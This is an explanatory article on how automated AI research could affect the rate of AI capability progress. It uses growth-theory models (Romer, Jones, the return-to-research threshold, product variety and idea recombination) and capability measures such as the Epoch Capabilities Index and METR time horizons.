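# How automated AI research affects the rate of AI capability progress

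## The question and the terms it needs

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that produces better AI systems: writing the code that trains a model, designing and running experiments, proposing new methods and judging the results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor, also do a growing share of the research.

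This creates a loop in which better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI. Nobody yet knows whether the loop speeds up AI progress, or by how much and for how long. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, and research also needs inputs that software cannot supply by itself, such as chips.

### Three kinds of speed-up

"AI speeds up AI progress" can mean at least three things. Suppose some measure of AI quality is 1 today and doubles every twelve months without automation.

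Automation might bring a one-time rise in level. For example, AI agents work through a backlog of small optimisations, the measure doubles once at the start, and progress then returns to its old pace but stays a year ahead of the old schedule. Automation might instead bring a lasting but constant speed-up, in which the doubling time drops from twelve months to six and stays there. Or it might bring self-sustaining acceleration, in which each doubling helps bring about the next. In the illustration below, the first doubling takes twelve months and every later one takes 80% as long as the one before.

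| Time from today | No automation | One-time rise | Constant speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 8 | 16 | 64 | 17 |
| 4 years | 16 | 32 | 256 | 148 |
| 4.5 years | 23 | 45 | 512 | 1,277 |

The accelerating path would be hard to identify from early data. After two years, it barely differs from the path without automation and is below the one-time rise. After four years, it is still below the constant speed-up, which it passes about three months later.

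Because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the previous one, the durations add up to 60 months, and the formula reaches infinity at the end of year five. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. If the nth doubling took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the growth rate would rise without limit while the level stayed finite on every date. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish three such outcomes for the economy as a whole. AI might permanently raise the growth rate of output, make that rate rise without bound (a "Type I" growth explosion), or produce infinite output in finite time (a "Type II" growth explosion).

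*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute. The definition holds those inputs fixed because AI companies have been hiring more people and buying more chips every year, and that alone could speed up progress.

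Suppose the methods for building AI become 10% better. If the improvements that researchers then add each month are also 10% larger, proportional growth stays constant. Growth fades if they are less than 10% larger and accelerates if they are more than 10% larger. Economists call the percentage response of one quantity to a 1% change in another an elasticity, so growth accelerates when this elasticity exceeds 1. A loop can pass that threshold for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A loop that never passes it can still raise the growth rate for as long as people and chips keep increasing, which is one way to get a lasting but constant speed-up.

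### Capabilities and how researchers measure them

Capabilities are what AI systems can do. No instrument measures them directly, and most of the work on acceleration leans on two summaries.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives each AI model a single capability score. Epoch collects results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and fits a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and can switch to harder benchmarks once models have mastered the old ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

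An ECI point has no natural unit, so whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of the index. Under this convention, gaining a constant number of points per year counts as steady growth, and progress accelerates only if that number rises.

The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. The horizon is measured in hours, a natural unit, so a doubling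 has a plain meaning. But the figure depends on the choice of tasks, and it is much shorter when the threshold is 80% success instead of 50%.

Both measures favour self-contained tasks with clear scoring, and Chan and colleagues point out that success on such tasks may not raise productivity at real work. A single number, such as an average over many benchmarks, also hides differences between skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could become very good at improving AI training while it improves more slowly at most other jobs.

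### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power, or compute, that a developer needs to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a target and track the training compute needed to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The more common way is to take the growth in capabilities, subtract the part that growth in training compute explains, and credit the rest to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity the same way, and both estimates have the same weakness, which is that the remainder includes anything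 the analyst failed to count. For AI, the obvious candidate is better training data. For the whole process of building a model, Cunningham and colleagues cite one published estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold, so the rate of algorithmic progress, the central quantity in the debate, is not known precisely.

A subtler problem is that some improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, yields large gains over older designs when training compute is plentiful and fairly small ones when it is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 lifts capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further adds nothing until the developer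 gets more chips. If real algorithms behave even partly like this, estimates based on past progress would overstate what better algorithms could do on fixed hardware.

Training efficiency is also an imperfect measure for the loop, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a finished model. Chan and colleagues observe that existing estimates of the return to AI research nevertheless use training efficiency, and they think it is unclear how best to combine it with running cost.

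### Three uses of compute

Training compute goes into the models a company releases. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, including trial runs that never lead to a product. Inference compute runs finished models for customers and for the company's own research.

Outsiders estimate training compute mostly from what developers disclose, and data on models since 2024 are scarce. How developers divide compute between uses is even harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the other 90% going to experiments. They found no public data on the share of research budgets that pays for inference. This share matters because inference spending is in effect what developers pay for the labor of AI systems that do research.

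### How the loop closes

An AI system's capabilities come from algorithmic efficiency and training compute. More capable systems add to research effort, which is the combined input of human researchers, AI agents and experiment compute. More research effort produces better algorithms, which raise efficiency and further increase capabilities.

AI can add more to research effort if models need less compute to run, so that the same chips support more AI researchers, or if models become more capable, so that each one contributes more. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI took the same compute to run as today's models, a single leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

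The strength of the whole circuit is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens all of it. If more capable agents propose twice as many ideas but have no more chips to test them on, research effort rises by much less than the agents' improvement would suggest. Efficiency also directly affects the next discovery, apart from anything AI contributes. If the easy improvements come first, past success makes further proportional gains harder.

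This kind of feedback is common in technology. For example, better chips run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ from other technologies in how much of the work on the next generation the current one could take over. More capable AI also creates a slower feedback loop by earning revenue that buys more chips and data. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration above excludes this loop because it holds compute fixed, but the loop could also speed up progress.

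### Why full automation does not settle the question

If AI could do all of AI research, a company's research staff might jump from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions. Progress would very likely speed up, but the jump would happen only once. The pace of progress after that would depend on whether each improvement enlarged the automated workforce fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

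Chan and colleagues express this balance as a single number, the return to research, *r*. Under full automation, progress fades over time if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* equals 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1. Shortages of compute and data could also slow progress, as could steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

Acceleration does not strictly require full automation either. Cunningham and colleagues' condition depends on how strongly better AI raises research effort, and AI that only assists people could in principle meet it. They also distinguish automation from automatability, the point at which AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing the research well after that point.

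### Two contested terms

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage quoted in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not say how fast it would be or where it would end.

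Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They consider infinite progress in finite time impossible, because some problems require sequential work and hardware speed is limited. An event that met their definition would therefore still not meet Cunningham and colleagues' definition.

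They also describe self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense. A gentle acceleration would clearly not be enough. It seems less certain that acceleration is strictly necessary, since a sudden jump to millions of automated researchers might compress a few years of progress into months before its effect faded.

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" is even less settled. Two of the economists from the September paper describe three uses in a note for METR. Some people apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others to improvement without human involvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used the third definition in June 2026. In his newsletter the same month, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version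 from a "prosaic" one, a compounding rise in the productivity of AI companies. Cunningham (2026) collects these and other definitions from 28 publications in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and finds that most of the terms appear only once.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a computer science survey of 1,250 papers, makes a different distinction. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a test suite. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the surveyed papers study the bounded kind.

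The sentence "recursive self-improvement has begun" can be trivially true or plainly false depending on who says it. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

### From Good's argument to the current models

Good's argument remained verbal for decades. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 on, tried to turn it into a question about how much cognitive ability comes back when an AI invests its own in better AI. He compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, where the average number of new neutrons per neutron, *k*, determines whether the reaction levels off or grows. A *k* below 1 corresponded to an "intelligence fizzle", just above 1 to a "combustion" and well above 1 to an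 explosion. The comparison is loose, because a reaction with a constant *k* above 1 grows exponentially, at a steady rate, and so would not count as accelerating in the sense of Cunningham and colleagues.

Economists came to the subject from the study of growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They showed that work which is essential but hard to improve can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, then modeled capabilities as rising with training compute and with work on better algorithms. In 2025 the debate narrowed to software, when Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automated research could set off a runaway feedback loop through software improvements alone. Anson Ho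 and Parker Whitfill replied that the debate needed experiments. By 2026 AI companies had begun to publish data on how much AI contributes to their own research. Cunningham and colleagues used these data to calculate roughly that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching that threshold.

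## Research as the production of ideas

The threshold at *r* = 1 comes from growth theory, which studies why countries get richer over the long run. Its models treat research as production, with researchers and existing knowledge as inputs and new ideas as the output. Economists built these models for human research. Applying them to AI takes one substitution, which can turn an equation in which growth slows into one in which it accelerates.

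### Constant research, constant growth

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) starts from the observation that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike other goods. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Romer gives the example of a company that makes disk drives. If it builds a second identical factory and doubles its workforce, it produces twice as much storage. If it also doubles the engineering hours spent on the design, so that each drive holds 30 megabytes instead of 20, it produces three times the original amount. Doubling every input more than doubles the output because both factories can use the same design, so the extra engineering hours can go into improving it.

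Romer observes that it costs as much to teach a second person to add as it did to teach the first, and that each person's skill is lost when they die. A trained AI model is more like a design than a human skill, because the developer pays for training once and can then copy the model at almost no cost. Every copy still needs chips to run on, however.

Romer's equation for the growth of ideas is

dA/dt = δ × H × A

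A is the stock of ideas (for Romer, a count of designs), dA/dt is its rate of increase, H is the human capital devoted to research, and δ is a constant for research productivity. Romer measures H in years of education and training, so a large population does not by itself produce fast growth. A appears on the right side of the equation because researchers build on earlier work. An engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer did a century ago because many problems have been solved since then.

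Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × H. A constant amount of research therefore produces constant proportional growth forever, and doubling the amount of research permanently doubles the growth rate.

This result depends on the productivity of researchers rising in exact proportion to A. If it rose less than proportionally, growth would slow. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose proportionality partly because it made the mathematics easier and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He also thought that theory could not settle whether they would run out.

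### Jones's objection

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts the predicted link between the amount of research and the growth rate. According to Jones (2002), the share of US workers engaged in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. Under Romer's equation, growth should have at least tripled, but it stayed roughly stable. It had already been stable for much longer. According to Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, an economist in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to US income per person since 1880 and extended the line to 1987 would have missed by only about 5%.

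Jones's remedy was to let research become harder as it advances. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the revised equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is now the number of researchers. The duplication parameter λ describes what happens when more of them work at the same time. With λ at 0.6, doubling the workforce raises the flow of discoveries by about 52% instead of 100%, because some people repeat each other's work or have to spend time coordinating. The difficulty parameter β describes how past success affects the next advance. Dividing by A shows its role more clearly:

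growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

Each time A doubles, the growth rate a given workforce can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. Setting β to 0 and λ to 1 gives Romer's equation, with the number of researchers in place of human capital. If β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still makes researchers more productive, but not by enough to keep proportional growth constant. If β is above 1, so few easy ideas remain that the same team adds less each year in absolute terms.

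β appears to be high for the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek infer that it has been above 0, since the number of researchers has long been growing while the growth rate of technology has been flat or falling. The most extensive study they know of estimates β at about 3. If so, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to an eighth, unless the research workforce grows to compensate.

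### What more human researchers achieve

In Jones's equation, if the number of researchers is constant, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If β is 1, for example, A rises by the same absolute amount each year. If A goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, it takes two more years to reach 4 and another four to reach 8.

Steady growth in technology requires a growing research workforce. The growth rate of technology, A, stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so technology must grow at λ/β times the rate at which the workforce, L, grows. This ratio is the return to research, *r*. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a value of about 0.32 for productivity in the US economy. At that value, a research workforce growing by 4% a year sustains productivity growth of about 1.3% a year. Jones concluded that the long-run growth rate depends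 on factors outside the research system, notably population growth.

A permanent increase in the size of the research workforce speeds up technological progress temporarily, while a permanent increase in the workforce's growth rate speeds it up permanently. Suppose the number of researchers rises tenfold overnight and then continues to grow at its old pace. The growth rate of technology jumps by a factor of 10^λ, but faster discovery also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth drifts back to its earlier rate. In the long run, the level of technology is 10^(λ/β) times what it would have been. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which is a lasting change in the growth rate.

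The table below gives an example with λ at 0.6 and *r* at 0.7. Before the jump, A doubles every year, which at these values requires research effort to grow about 2.7-fold a year.

| Time since the tenfold rise | Growth rate compared with no rise | Level of A compared with no rise |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 4.0 times | Same |
| 1 year | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 years | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |
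| 5 years | 1.04 times | 4.8 times |
| Long run | Same | 5.0 times |

During the first months, this would look like a dramatic acceleration. After five years, the growth rate would be almost back to its old value, and A would be permanently a little over two years ahead of its old schedule. The gain is even smaller with *r* at 0.32, the value for the US economy. At that value, ten times as many researchers eventually yield about twice the level of technology.

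The calculation would be the same if the extra researchers were AI systems, as long as their number did not depend on A. A company that bought a fixed number of AI researchers and never improved them would get a level effect.

### When better technology enlarges the workforce

For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people produced more ideas. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population. Kremer's equations produce accelerating growth. According to the research that Erdil and Besiroglu review, this acceleration lasted until the demographic transition around 1900, when rising income stopped leading to larger families.

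AI could restore the link in a more direct form. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that a company has a fixed amount of compute, C. If A measures how efficiently its AI systems use compute, the number of AI researchers it can run is

L = C × A

Doubling efficiency halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, so the same chips support twice as many. Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives

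dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, only the last factor changes over time. As A increases, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. Growth therefore accelerates when λ/β is above 1, which is the condition *r* > 1.

The two parameters have opposing effects when A doubles. The company gets twice as many AI researchers, who together make discoveries 2^λ times as fast, but the next proportional gain becomes 2^β times as hard.

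Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around the turn of the century had already made this substitution in equations for AI systems that speed up improvements in computer hardware. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) go through the same derivation in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, and conclude that accelerating growth is plausible enough to prepare for.

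Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which reduces to the same threshold in the simple model. Their condition is that the strengths of two feedback paths add up to more than 1. One path runs directly from existing methods to new ones and has strength 1−β. The other runs from better methods through more capable AI to new methods. In the simple model its strength is λ, because a 1% rise in A means 1% more AI researchers. The sum 1−β+λ is above 1 exactly when *r* is.

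### Two cases

If λ is 0.6, then β is 0.5 when *r* is 1.2 and about 0.86 when *r* is 0.7. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Length of the tenth doubling, compared with the first | 0.54 | 5.0 |
| Time for the first ten doublings, in units of the first | 7.5 | 25 |
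| Time for all doublings after the tenth, in the same units | 7.5 | Unlimited |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. If the first takes a year, all ten take 7.5 years at *r* = 1.2, compared with 10 years at a constant growth rate and 25 years at *r* = 0.7. Passing the threshold makes only a modest difference at first, but the effect later becomes dramatic, because at *r* = 1.2 the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 15 years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow the formula that far, and how closely it could do so depends on how long each round of improvement takes.

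*r* determines whether growth speeds up, but λ also affects how quickly it does so. If *r* stays at 1.2 but λ is 0.3 instead of 0.6, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 29 times as long as the first doubling instead of 15 times. Forecasting the pace therefore requires an estimate of λ as well as *r*.

Papers also use these letters differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β, while Shah and colleagues use it for λ/β, as here. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, so the condition looks identical, but elsewhere their values usually differ. The accelerating case above has an *r* of 1.2 in the sense used here and 1.1 in Ord's, and the fading case has 0.7 and about 0.74. Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for the β used here, whereas Trammell and Korinek write φ for 1−β.

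### Below the threshold with growing compute

Holding compute fixed is a useful test of whether the loop can sustain itself, but AI companies keep adding chips. If compute grows steadily and *r* is below 1, the same equation implies that A's growth rate settles at *r*/(1−*r*) times the growth rate of compute. At that rate, the contribution of new chips exactly offsets the net loss from growing difficulty.

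At *r* = 0.7 this factor is 2.3. If compute doubles every year, A doubles 2.3 times a year, compared with 0.7 times if a human research workforce doubled every year. The loop more than triples the long-run growth rate of A for a given growth in inputs, even though it is too weak to accelerate by itself. Trammell and Korinek derive the same multiplier for an economy in which the stock of machines limits research.

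As *r* approaches 1, the multiplier becomes very large. It is 9 at *r* = 0.9, although growth then takes longer to reach its final rate. If compute is growing, progress could look similar for years whether *r* is slightly below 1 or slightly above it. Whether *r* exceeds 1 makes a sharp difference in theory, but it may matter less for the next few years of AI progress than how far *r* is from 1 and how fast compute grows.

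The threshold falls further if the proceeds of growth can buy every input. Erdil and Besiroglu model a whole economy in which AI can replace human workers and people invest part of what the economy produces in more machines, including AI workers. If doubling the machines would double output at a given level of technology, any positive return to research is enough for growth to accelerate. Even if that return is only 0.32, growth accelerates as long as a 1% increase in machines raises output by more than 0.68%. A return far too low for a software loop on fixed chips can therefore be enough for the economy as a whole. This wider loop is likely to be slower because it depends on factories, power plants and investment.

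### How far to trust the equation

Jones's model has some support from economic history. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that it accounts for accelerating growth in the distant past, for the absence of acceleration since the middle of the 20th century, when population growth slowed, and for a maximum long-run growth rate close to that of population. They also think it is hard to get good evidence for choosing between growth theories, and they give some weight to rival accounts in which institutions matter most. All of this evidence comes from human researchers, whose number grew by a few per cent a year. Applying the model to AI means extending it to workforces that might multiply many times over within a few years, far outside the range in which economists have been able to check it.

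Replacing L with C × A adds assumptions, including full automation. If people still did half of the research and AI did the other half, and each could replace the other, a 1% rise in A would increase total research labour by only 0.5%. *r* would then have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate.

The same arithmetic applies if the efficiency of training AI systems and the efficiency of running them improve at different rates, because L = C × A is correct only if the rates are equal. If doubling training efficiency let the same chips run 41% more AI researchers instead of 100% more, the condition would again be *r* > 2. If running efficiency improved faster than training efficiency, the threshold would be below 1.

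Shah and colleagues mention two other simplifications, which have opposite effects. The model treats thinking as the only input to research, although AI researchers also need compute for experiments, so it is likely to overestimate growth. It also holds compute fixed, although companies are buying more, and this lowers its estimate of growth. It is not obvious which simplification matters more.

Treating λ and β as constant is another simplification. Their true values may change as the field advances, and Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that they stay the same. In the accelerating case above, β starts at 0.5. If it rose by 0.01 with every doubling of A, it would reach 0.6 after ten doublings and cancel the advantage of the larger workforce. Growth would speed up throughout a thousandfold improvement and slow down afterwards. Ord defends such models by arguing that a curve that must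 eventually flatten can still follow the accelerating formula over a wide range of capabilities, and that the formula is useful if it describes that range better than an equally simple alternative. The practical question is then how long *r* would stay above 1, which cannot be estimated from a model that assumes constant parameters.

### More labour or better labour

The most far-reaching assumption is that research labour can be added up into a single quantity. In the model, doubling A gives the company twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Nothing in the equations makes them more intelligent, so Ord says this is not really a model of an intelligence explosion. He calls what it describes an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He thinks modelling a rise in intelligence remains an important gap.

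He suggests that the model might serve as a lower bound, because AI researchers could always spend some of their effort on making models better instead of cheaper, and presumably would whenever that helped more. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the rest of the model is right. Actual progress could be slower than the supposed lower bound if AI researchers have too little compute for experiments, or if people still do part of the work.

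The extent to which quantity can substitute for quality could also differ from what a single L implies. If a problem requires an idea that a given model is very unlikely to have, a million copies may achieve little more than a thousand, while one better model might solve it. A researcher who works twice as fast also avoids much of the duplication that comes with hiring a second one, so a λ estimated from growing headcounts may understate the benefit of faster or better AI. But it may overstate the benefit of more copies, because human researchers differ in training and interests and so try different things, whereas identical copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas.

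## Many specialised agents

The equations above treat AI researchers as identical, so a company gets more research only by running more of them. Developers of automated research systems often divide the work among specialised agents. According to *Agora* (2026), a supervisor agent in Google's AI co-scientist assigns queued tasks to such agents. A company could therefore expand its research effort by adding new kinds of agents as well as by running more copies of one kind. Either step could speed up research temporarily, but it would raise the growth rate permanently only if progress kept adding new kinds or copies fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

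### Why variety can raise output

In Romer's growth model, a new idea is a design for a new input to production, such as a new kind of machine. The textbook chapter *Product Variety* (2008) points out that the new machine does not have to be better than the existing ones. It helps because a company gains less from each additional machine of the same kind. For example, a workshop with ten lathes gains more from its first drill than from an eleventh lathe.

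Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, give the resulting formula for output as

Y = (A × L)^α × K^(1−α)

A is the number of designs, L the number of production workers, K the total amount of capital, and α a constant between 0 and 1. If α is 0.6, doubling the number of designs raises output by 52% with the same workers and total capital. The economy then has twice as many kinds of machine, with half as much capital in each kind.

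This benefit alone does not sustain growth. Romer got lasting growth from a separate assumption, that each new design makes researchers proportionally better at finding the next. In his model, machines produce goods and people do the research. If the machines are replaced by AI agents that do research, greater variety could also speed up the discovery of new varieties.

### Dividing fixed compute among specialists

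The following example is purely illustrative and does not come from the growth literature. A company divides a fixed amount of compute, now called K, among N types of agent. If x₁ is the compute that the first type gets, x₂ the second type's share and so on, total research effort is

R = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + x_N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how well one type can do another type's work. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here equals 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 1 the types are interchangeable, and only the total amount of compute matters.

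If every type gets an equal share, K/N, the formula becomes

R = (N × (K/N)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = K × N^((1−ρ)/ρ)

At ρ = 0.8, the exponent on N is 0.25, so doubling the number of types adds about 19% to research effort. Whether adding types can sustain growth depends on how quickly new ones appear. Suppose they appear at a rate proportional to R and nothing else affects that rate.

| ρ | σ | Gain in R from doubling N | Growth rate of N over time |
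|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | None | Falls |
| 0.8 | 5 | 19% | Falls |
| 0.67 | 3 | 41% | Falls |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | Constant |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 183% | Rises |

Growth continues without slowing only if ρ is at most 0.5. At ρ = 0.8, each doubling of the number of types, N, takes 1.7 times as long as the one before. Doubling research effort, R, requires sixteen times as many types, or four doublings of N. If the first doubling of N takes a year, doubling R takes about ten years.

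A ρ of 0.5 is a demanding requirement, because it means that doubling the number of specialities is worth as much as doubling the company's chips. The first few specialities might be that valuable, for instance if a company had agents that wrote code but none that checked results, but the hundredth seems unlikely to be. A general-purpose model can also take on many roles when given different instructions, which suggests that types of AI agent are often fairly close substitutes.

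Existing types might also make it easier to design new ones, as in Jones's equation. Growth then accelerates if *r* × (1−ρ)/ρ exceeds 1, where *r* is the number of doublings of N per doubling of cumulative research effort. At ρ = 0.8, *r* would have to exceed 4. In the previous section, *r* only had to exceed 1 because doubling A doubled the whole AI workforce. Here, doubling N increases research effort by only about a fifth. A company that relied on variety alone would therefore be far less likely to reach self-sustaining acceleration than one whose agents also became cheaper or better.

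### When variety spreads research thinner

In the 1990s, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young, Peter Howitt and other economists used product variety to answer Jones's objection to Romer. In their models, a larger population develops more kinds of product, so research effort per product stays the same and each product improves at the same exponential rate. A rise in population therefore brings a one-off gain in variety, which raises output but not the growth rate, as Philip Trammell explains in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*.

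These models account for the same history as Jones's, but in them the cause is effort spreading across more products rather than research becoming more difficult. If AI multiplied the number of researchers, the result in these models would depend on whether the new researchers worked on existing products or started new ones.

Trammell's paper *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* identifies an implausible consequence of this approach. If spreading researchers across more products slows growth, concentrating the same researchers on fewer products should speed it up. The models also assume that large enough quantities of old products can make up for a lack of new ones, so the loss of variety would not cancel the gain. Taken literally, almost all of them imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its product range fast enough. Trammell notes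 that any country, or even a single company, could have tried this. A working paper with the same argument, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), considers a less extreme case and calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the product variety of early modern times would be worth as much as a one-time, roughly hundredfold rise in output.

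According to Trammell, only Young's model avoids the problem, because in that model extra researchers on the same product achieve very little. The pace of improvement rises roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of their number. If that relationship were exact and used natural logarithms, going from a thousand researchers to a million would raise the pace by only 36%.

Trammell sees two possibilities for automated research if this family of models is right. The first is that there is a maximum rate at which a given product can improve, however many AI researchers work on it. Growth could still accelerate after full automation, since machines would build more machines and get better at doing so, but the acceleration might be relatively slow. The second possibility, which he thinks is much less plausible, is that economies have always wasted most of their research effort on duplicated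 work. AI researchers that coordinated well could then produce extremely fast growth just by working on fewer things, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than earlier generations of human researchers. His best guess is that growing difficulty explains most of the long decline in research productivity.

In these models of an economy, products multiply because each innovator needs its own monopoly to recover its costs. An AI company that controls all its agents can instead assign them to a few promising directions. The pressure to spread out still exists between companies, since rivals that keep their methods secret will solve some of the same problems separately.

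An estimate of β from a single method or benchmark would overstate how quickly AI research as a whole is getting harder if the field works like the model of Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026). In that model, each technology becomes harder to improve until the company behind it runs out of ideas and leaves the market. Newcomers then introduce technologies with more room for improvement, so overall growth stays constant even though progress on each one eventually stops.

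### Recombining existing ideas

A growing stock of ideas could also make research easier, because researchers can combine old ideas into new ones. The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model on this process in 1998, and Agrawal and colleagues used it to study AI.

In their version, a researcher can draw on only A^(1−β) of the A existing ideas. At β = 0.5, a researcher knows 10 ideas when the world has 100, and 20 when it has 400. Ten ideas have 2^10, or about a thousand, possible combinations, and 20 ideas have about a million. Most combinations are worthless, so discoveries also depend on how well researchers can find the good ones, which the model represents with a parameter here called θ. Given Z possible combinations, a researcher's discoveries are proportional to (Z^θ − 1)/θ.

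When θ is zero, this reduces to the logarithm of Z. Discoveries then rise only in proportion to the number of ideas a researcher knows, and the model becomes Jones's equation. Even a small positive θ eventually leads to a very different outcome. The table compares the two cases for a fixed number of researchers, with all growth rates relative to the first row.

| Existing ideas | Ideas one researcher knows | Growth rate of ideas, θ = 0 | Growth rate of ideas, θ = 0.1 |
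|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 0.13 | 4.0 |

At θ = 0.1, growth slows at first and then accelerates without limit. Trammell and Korinek show that a permanently positive θ leads to infinite output in finite time, so they conclude that θ is presumably zero today. Agrawal and colleagues rule out the explosion by assuming that θ declines to zero as ideas accumulate, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search method. Under this assumption, better AI search speeds up growth for a time but leaves the long-run rate unchanged. They chose it partly because growth without limit would break any reasonable growth model, which is a reason of convenience and provides little evidence about what AI can do.

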